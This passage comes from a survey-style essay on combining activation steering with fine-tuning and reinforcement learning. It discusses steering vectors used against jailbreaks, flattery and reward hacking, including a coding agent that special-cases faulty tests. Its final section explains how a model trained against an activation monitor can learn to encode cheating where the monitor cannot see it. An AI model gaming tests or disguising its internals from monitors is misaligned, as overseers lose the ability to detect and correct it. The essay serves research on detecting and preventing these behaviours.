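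They also did not compare steering with models trained into the same behaviours. Trained safeguards can erode too. Guan and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning undid much of DPO's protection, so developers have to retest a model after fine-tuning, whichever method they used. Run-time steering has an advantage here, because a developer can compute a new vector from the fine-tuned model. This doesn't help with models whose weights are public, because users can run them without the vector.

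### Whether larger models will resist steering

Steering at run time could also fail if the model's own later layers cancelled the vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment that added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping everything the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, the steering effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. The effect depended on the vector staying in the residual stream through most of the layers, so a model could undo the steering if its middle layers learned to write the opposite of an unusual vector.

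*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post from April 2026, argues that this kind of recovery will become a serious problem as models improve. Weak steering fails because the model recovers from it, and strong steering makes the model incoherent. If the usable range of strengths between the two shrinks as models become more capable, it may eventually vanish. The post describes this as especially worrying for evaluators who use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

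The post's evidence is a small experiment that the author had Claude run on Google's Gemma 3 models. The steering vector was the difference between activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon. The experiment tested whether steering could make a model call the bird an owl while leaving it able to solve five simple Python problems. Smaller models gave the wrong answer fairly easily. Larger ones became incoherent before they gave it, so no steering strength met both conditions. The three smallest models showed a similar pattern on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet.

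Commenters objected that this was the simplest possible form of steering. One recommended steering at more layers and using more varied questions. The same commenter had developed a different method that steers through the structure of the weights, and with it saw no clear decline with size on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. Another suggested that Google's safety training of its open models might have interfered with steering, but the author thought this unlikely.

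The choice of task is probably a bigger weakness. The author suspected that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make a false claim harder to impose even if these models don't resist steering in general. Results on other tasks support this explanation. In the tests by Wu, Yu and colleagues, preference-trained vectors scored slightly higher on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 than on the 12-billion-parameter version, and Herbster and colleagues made a 70-billion-parameter model much more honest.

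The author accepted that better methods might keep up with larger models, but pointed out that safety would then depend on someone continuing to find them. RLHF also needs new work for each model, but during training the developer gets a reward score for every response and can see when the method stops working. A steering vector provides no such score, so a developer who depends on one would have to retest it on every new model.

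## Using steering together with reinforcement learning

Many researchers see feedback training as a way to set a model's general behaviour, and steering as a quick way to correct a particular fault only where needed. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) argue for this division using the example of jailbreaks, which keep appearing after a model's release. Most requests are harmless, but retraining the model to stop one attack can change its behaviour for every user. Stickland and colleagues would instead use a classifier to flag suspicious prompts and steer the model only on those.

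Earlier attempts to combine the two methods gave mixed results. A vector and fine-tuning together raised Llama 2's sycophancy by more than the sum of their separate effects, but a vector added nothing to LoRA on the newer Gemini model. Steering can also be applied during training, or used to produce the rewards or training examples. Conversely, a reward can be used to choose the vector, as in MISVO's search for one just before the output layer. A combination is worth using only if it beats simpler options such as training for longer or on better data, and few of these experiments tested that.

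### Preventative steering

Training data often teach a model something unwanted along with something useful. For example, medical answers might be accurate but flattering. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The gradient shows why pushing a model towards flattery during training can prevent it from learning to flatter.

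Suppose the log-odds of a flattering answer are w + s, where w comes from the weights and s from the vector. If a share q of the training answers are flattering, the slope of the usual fine-tuning loss with respect to w is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \sigma(w+s) - q$$

Suppose the model starts at w = −3, which makes 5% of its answers flattering, and 88% of the training answers are flattering. Without a vector, the slope starts at −0.83, and training raises w to 2. With a vector that contributes s = 4, 73% of the model's answers are flattering at the start of training, so the slope starts at −0.15 and training raises w only to −2. After the developer removes the vector, 12% of the model's answers are flattering, compared with 88% if it had been trained without the vector.

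At s = 5, this part of the loss would have zero slope. With a stronger vector, training would change the weights to produce less flattery than they did at the start. A real model is more complicated, because a vector also affects other behaviours and the weights may learn the trait in a form that the vector doesn't supply.

Chen and colleagues mainly compared preventative steering with subtracting the vector after training, and found that preventative steering did less harm to general ability. A developer who can identify the flattering answers could also remove the cause by rewriting or deleting them. Preventative steering is more attractive when the trait appears throughout data that the developer needs to keep.

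### Vectors that help a model learn

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* uses a similar idea to improve mathematics. For each training question, the researchers let the original model write its own answer, then compared the activations on that answer with those on the reference answer from the dataset:

$$\delta_i = \bar h(x_i, y_i^{\mathrm{ref}}) - \bar h(x_i, y_i^{\mathrm{own}})$$

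Here h̄ is the average activation over the answer's tokens at a middle layer. During fine-tuning, they rotated the activations on the reference answer slightly towards this direction. They used no steering vector at test time, so any improvement had to come from the fine-tuned weights.

The table gives accuracy averaged over three training runs. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With vectors |
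|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 58.81% | 62.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 77.66% | 80.74% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 25.80% | 27.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 42.47% | 46.20% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 42.47% | 47.07% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH, with answers by Qwen3-8B | 18.13% | 33.47% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 46.13% | 46.47% |

The direction of the vectors matters. On GSM8K, replacing them with random ones lowered the smallest model's accuracy to 54.82%, and reversing an averaged version of the vector lowered it to 54.58%.

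The researchers suggest that the vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers, which leaves the weights to learn what makes the answers correct. Two results fit this explanation, though it still needs a causal test. Training changed the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector, with a cosine of about −0.05, whereas ordinary fine-tuning moved them partly along the vector. Adding the vector at test time also made the model worse, even though the model had been trained with it.

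It would also explain the failure on code. The vector from reference programs pointed partly away from the direction that separated programs that passed their tests from programs that failed (cosine −0.45). A vector built from passing and failing programs did slightly better, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 64.8% to 66.0% in a single run.

All these runs went through the data once, so they don't show whether a second pass would have closed the gap. In one run without any vectors, a different loss function, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, raised the smallest model to 61.09%, more than half of the gain.

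The same paper's results on answers from other models weaken the case for vectors more. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 74.83% on GSM8K without vectors when it trained on answers written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The better answers raised accuracy by about 16 points, but adding vectors gave no further improvement, with scores of 74.83% or 74.68% depending on the method. The largest gain in the table also shrinks with better answers. Qwen3-8B's long reasoning suited the small student badly, but the student reached 41.6% on MATH without a vector when trained on answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The technique is therefore most useful when examples that suit the model are unavailable.

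### When every sampled answer is wrong

The same researchers used a vector to get more out of reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward of each sampled answer with the average for its question, then divides the difference by the standard deviation to get the answer's advantage:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The reward r_k is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The policy gradient is then also zero, and only the KL penalty can still change the weights on that question.

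This happens often on hard questions. A model that succeeds one time in ten gets eight wrong answers in a row 43% of the time.

To get a signal from these groups, the researchers computed a correctness direction before training. They used the checker to label a sample of the model's answers, then subtracted the average activation on wrong answers from the average on correct ones. During reinforcement learning, they measured how far each wrong answer's activations lay along this direction, standardised the result within the group, multiplied it by 0.1, and added it to the advantage. A wrong answer one standard deviation above its group's average therefore gets an advantage of 0.1 instead of zero. As a result, training favours wrong answers whose activations resemble those of correct answers. These wrong answers may contain sound steps that end in a slip.

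The average gain was small. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.60% | 0.51 |
| GRPO with the correctness direction | 78.13% | 0.93 |
| GRPO with an entropy-based signal | 78.64% | 0.80 |
| GRPO with both | 78.87% | 0.59 |

The difference of 0.53 points between the first two rows is smaller than the variation between runs. The entropy-based signal gives tokens in these groups an advantage that depends on how uncertain the model was. It did slightly better without a correctness direction. A random direction gave 77.54% in a single run, so the choice of direction may matter, but the evidence is weak.

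Llama-3.2-3B improved more, from 81.83% to 84.49% on GSM8K and from 26.6% to 32.0% on MATH problems outside its training data. These figures also come from single runs. The researchers point out that Llama was the weakest of their three models, so it produced the most wrong answers for the method to use.

They did not try longer training or insert known correct solutions into the failed groups. Sampling more answers is another obvious alternative. With 32 samples instead of eight, a model that succeeds one time in ten would get every answer wrong only about 3% of the time. This takes four times as much computation on those questions, but it gives training a real success to reinforce.

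### Steering a judge

A steering vector can also influence training through the reward. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to steer a model that judges answers, so a developer can specify a new preference with a few examples instead of training a reward model.

The method gives the judge up to 130 labelled examples and records the average output of each attention head at the last token. A search then selects the heads that are most useful for judging. To score a new answer, the method inserts the stored averages at those heads, prompts the judge to say whether the answer meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

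On RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 77.24% of the time with steering and 71.97% with an ordinary request to judge. LoRA training on the same number of examples as steering gave 73.56%, and steering with only 12 examples gave 76.06%. On the hardest conversations, however, steering lowered accuracy from 58.59% to 57.06%. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, scored 87.63% on the whole test.

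The researchers also tested judges on pairs in which the wrong answer had a feature that judges tend to overrate. When the wrong answer was longer, the unsteered judge picked the correct one 1.4% of the time. After steering with 80 examples of this kind, it was right 78.4% of the time. GPT-4o, which wasn't given the 80 examples, was right 3.9% of the time. Steering could help a developer correct the judge after just noticing a reward hack, but it doesn't protect against biases that nobody has noticed.

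The LoRA comparison used three passes through a very small dataset, and the study did not compare the steered judge with a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. It also tested the judge on fixed pairs, without training a policy on its scores. Such training would reward answers that the judge overrates, and Gao and colleagues' work on overoptimisation suggests that a policy can learn to produce them. The judge picks the wrong answer in nearly a quarter of pairs, so a policy would have many errors to exploit.

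### Training on steered reasoning

Steering can also supply training examples. Models that reason at length often check an answer they already have, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a vector that discourages these checks, then tested whether other models could learn the shorter style from text generated with steering.

To build the vector, Vitenko trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. He then took 35 places in one solution by Qwen3-1.7B where the model was about to start a check. In the description of each, he replaced the prediction of what came next with one in which the solution just continued. He averaged the differences between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions, and rescaled the result to get the vector. VERS adds it at paragraph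 breaks while the model reasons.

On GSM8K, steering with the vector cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. A prompt asking for a concise solution cut tokens by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy. With the vector, accuracy fell more on competition problems, by 3 to 7 points across four model sizes, perhaps because more of the checks in those solutions are necessary.

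For the training experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote four ordinary and four steered solutions to each of several thousand MATH questions. Vitenko fine-tuned some copies of the model on the shortest correct solution to each question. He trained others with DPO, mostly on pairs that preferred a short correct solution to a long one. Each method had one version with ordinary solutions and one with steered solutions, so the experiment separates the effect of steering from the effect of choosing short examples. None of the trained copies used the vector at test time:

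| Training | Tokens saved, mixed questions | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved, hard questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, ordinary solutions | 0.2% | −0.52 points | 2.1% | −0.88 points |
| Fine-tuning, steered solutions | 33.2% | −0.85 points | 28.7% | −1.44 points |
| DPO, ordinary solutions | 8.5% | −0.12 points | 7.7% | −0.25 points |
| DPO, steered solutions | 9.7% | −0.40 points | 9.7% | −0.50 points |

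Steered solutions made a large difference to supervised fine-tuning and almost none to DPO. This is probably because DPO learns from the contrast between the two solutions in a pair, and pairing a short ordinary solution with a long one already provides that contrast. Supervised fine-tuning only imitates its examples, so they need to be in the style the developer wants.

For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the comparison with ordinary solutions is essential because it shows that steering did not produce the saving in tokens. DPO on the model's steered solutions reduced token use by 15% to 19% with no clear loss of accuracy, but DPO on its ordinary solutions reduced it by 23% to 25%. Accuracy was about a point lower on average with the ordinary solutions, so steering may have made the model slightly more cautious.

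Fine-tuning on steered solutions was also not clearly better than leaving the vector in place. On the same two sets of questions, the steered 8B model lost 0.02 and 0.31 points of accuracy, less than the model trained on its solutions. Training is still convenient for a developer who wants to serve the model without special software. Vitenko trained each copy once and for one pass through the data, so the experiment doesn't show what longer training would do.

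### Steering against reward hacking

If reinforcement learning has left a model with a tendency to cheat, a developer can try to suppress that tendency with a steering vector while the model runs. Meek, Cox and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) on Qwen3.5-27B, a model that can work through a programming task over many steps.

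Their tasks had faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty tests and returned the expected outputs, or it could submit a correct program that would fail. The researchers also gave the model the original tasks with working tests, to see whether steering reduced its ability to program.

They built one direction from the model's own reasoning. A language model labelled sentences in which Qwen planned to cheat and sentences in which it declined to. The direction is the difference between the average activations for these two kinds of sentence, after subtracting the rest of the reasoning from each. It came from only 24 task transcripts. One way to use it is capping, which changes an activation only if it goes too far in the cheating direction v:

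$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v\cdot h - \tau)\,v$$

The threshold is τ, and as in Herbster and colleagues' selective steering, tokens on the right side of it stay unchanged. The researchers also trained vectors by gradient descent to make 108 cheating sentences less likely and sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely. Each setting had 60 runs on the faulty tasks and 60 on the originals. These are some of the results:

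| Setting | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Prompt against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Averaged direction, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Averaged direction, subtracted at strength 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Trained vector, capped at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Trained vector, added at strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Trained vector, added at strength 20 | 0% | 95% | 72% |

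Steering nearly eliminated cheating in tasks that could last 120 turns, a much harder test than a multiple-choice question, though zero cheating in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of a few percent. Its effect on programming ability is less certain. The apparent improvement from 75% to 82% is four extra solutions in 60 runs, and the researchers tried about 20 settings, so the best one probably benefited from luck. The fall to 63% is seven fewer solutions.

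The averaged direction is also confounded. The model usually declined to cheat when it was about to finish, so steering it away from cheating also steers it towards submitting whatever it has. This may explain some of the rise in honest submissions.

A prompt did about as well as most of the vectors. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile, and showed that most of the prompt's benefit disappeared when the user added one sentence telling the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. But they did not test the vectors against the same sentence, so the experiment does not show whether steering avoids this weakness.

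Subtracting the direction from programming also reduced cheating on ordinary questions with a flawed scoring rule, from 42% to 28%. A trained vector with target sentences better suited to these questions reduced cheating to 6%, but the share of broken answers rose from 4% to 11%.

The researchers did not retrain the model with repaired tests or with a penalty for cheating. The result supports steering as a quick repair for a model already in use, but it does not show that steering is better than removing the incentive to cheat from training.

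### Training a model to tolerate a vector

Steering strongly enough to stop an attack can make a model's ordinary answers worse. A classifier that decides when to steer only partly solves this, because it makes mistakes. Stickland and colleagues used a simple classifier on Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations, and it labelled fewer than 60% of a set of harmless questions as safe until layer 20 of 32.

Their method, KL-then-steer, trains the model so that steering does less harm when the classifier is wrong. It adds a random steering vector v during training and minimises

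$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta,v}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

on ordinary questions x. Here π_{θ,v} is the model in training with the vector applied, and π_ref is the original model without it. The loss is lowest when the steered model answers exactly as the original would. The vectors come from concepts such as crime and anger, with random strengths in both directions, and some training batches have no vector.

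A model can learn to ignore steering on ordinary questions and still be protected by it against jailbreaks, because the training doesn't include jailbreaks. Suppose a vector adds 3 to the log-odds of a refusal. Training adjusts the weights to cancel most of that increase on ordinary questions, but the vector can still have nearly its full effect on jailbreaks. Steering may therefore do little to stop an attack that closely resembles an ordinary question.

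The best version reduced successful jailbreaks by 44% and lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, by 1.5%. Hand-written jailbreaks worked on the original model about 20% of the time, so a cut of that size would leave roughly 11%. Stickland and colleagues say they were not trying to bring the rate close to zero.

The researchers also compared KL-then-steer with training directly for safety using DPO. They trained the DPO baseline on general conversations and the same pairs of harmless and harmful responses that produced the steering vector, and found that DPO made the model more robust without reducing its general ability. They also combined the methods by adding the DPO weight changes to the model trained to tolerate steering. The main advantage of KL-then-steer over DPO is that developers can reuse the trained model to steer other behaviors. Without retraining, the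 researchers steered the same model against sycophancy, and it agreed with users' wrong suggestions less often and answered more questions correctly than the original model did at the same steering strength.

### Adding a vector after fine-tuning

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, apply a steering vector to a model that has already been fine-tuned. To build the vector, they have the model answer multiple-choice questions. For each question it gets wrong, they subtract the activation on the model's answer from the activation on the correct one, and then they average these differences. They also search for the best layer and strength. The process takes under two minutes.

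Across three models, the best versions raised accuracy by 10.1% on tests of social bias, 5.2% on moral judgements, and 34.8% on TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test combined. They did not reliably improve results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The vectors also helped when the prompt already contained ten worked examples.

The test of the vector on top of fine-tuning used one model, Vicuna-7B, and one dataset, TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning alone improved accuracy by 9%, the vector alone by 22%, and the vector applied after fine-tuning by a further 27%. Cui and Chen also report that prior fine-tuning made no detectable difference once they had applied the vector, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If all the figures are percentage points from the same tests, fine-tuning and the vector together gained 36 points, 14 more than the vector alone. Either the figures are averages over different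 comparisons, or the test was too noisy to detect a large difference.

The fine-tuned model was also a weak baseline, because Cui and Chen downloaded it instead of training their own. They did not test whether more training or better examples would have matched the vector. In the Gemini trial, Turner and Kurzeja trained a LoRA on the same questions as the vector, and the LoRA did at least as well. So the Vicuna result shows that a vector can improve on one particular fine-tuned model, but it provides little evidence about fine-tuning in general.

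Although the vectors improved results on these tasks, they lowered accuracy on MMLU, by an average of 13 points for the TruthfulQA vectors and 21 for the sycophancy vectors. This was mostly because the search had chosen very high strengths. Limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average loss to 9%. Cui and Chen recommend using a strength of about 1 and switching the vector off for other tasks.

### When training makes a direction less informative

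A direction that reveals cheating may stop doing so if developers train against it. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and a monitor reads only the first. Honest work gives (0, 1) and cheating gives (2, 1). Cheating earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.4, so a developer subtracts half of the monitor's reading from the reward. Cheating now earns 0 while honest work still earns 0.4, so training favours honest work. But if the model sometimes represents cheating as (0, 3), the monitor reads 0 and the cheating earns the full reward of 1. Training will then reinforce cheating that the monitor doesn't detect.

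Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon had the same structure, except that the penalty applied to written reasoning. Meek and colleagues warn that capable models can learn to disguise their activations when trained against a monitor. They used their cheating direction only while the model ran, which kept it out of training. The direction would re-enter training if the developer trained a later model on answers selected for a low reading.

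Of the combinations above, using the correctness direction in GRPO carries this risk most directly. Training reinforces wrong answers that have a high reading on this direction, so the model can increase its reward by making its activations look correct without improving its answers. The small weight of 0.1 limits this pressure, and the checker still rewards correct answers. A steered judge is less exposed if it is a separate model, because the policy can affect the judge's activations only through the text it writes, though the policy can still learn to write text that fools the judge.

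Preventative steering could also mislead a developer, even though it does not reward a low reading. In the mathematics experiments, adding a vector during fine-tuning made the model learn changes almost perpendicular to that vector. If the same happened with flattery, the model might learn to flatter through some other direction, and a check along the original vector would not detect it. Training a model to tolerate steering could make it harder to steer later, because the model learns to counteract vectors on ordinary prompts, where a developer may want to use them.

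Developers can test for this by judging the model's behaviour without using the direction. Before and after training, they would collect answers, have people or a reliable program label them, and measure how well the direction predicts the labels. If the readings improve while the labels do not, training has changed what the direction measures. They would also need a detection method that was not used in training, such as tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, because a new vector computed from the trained model would depend on the same labels.
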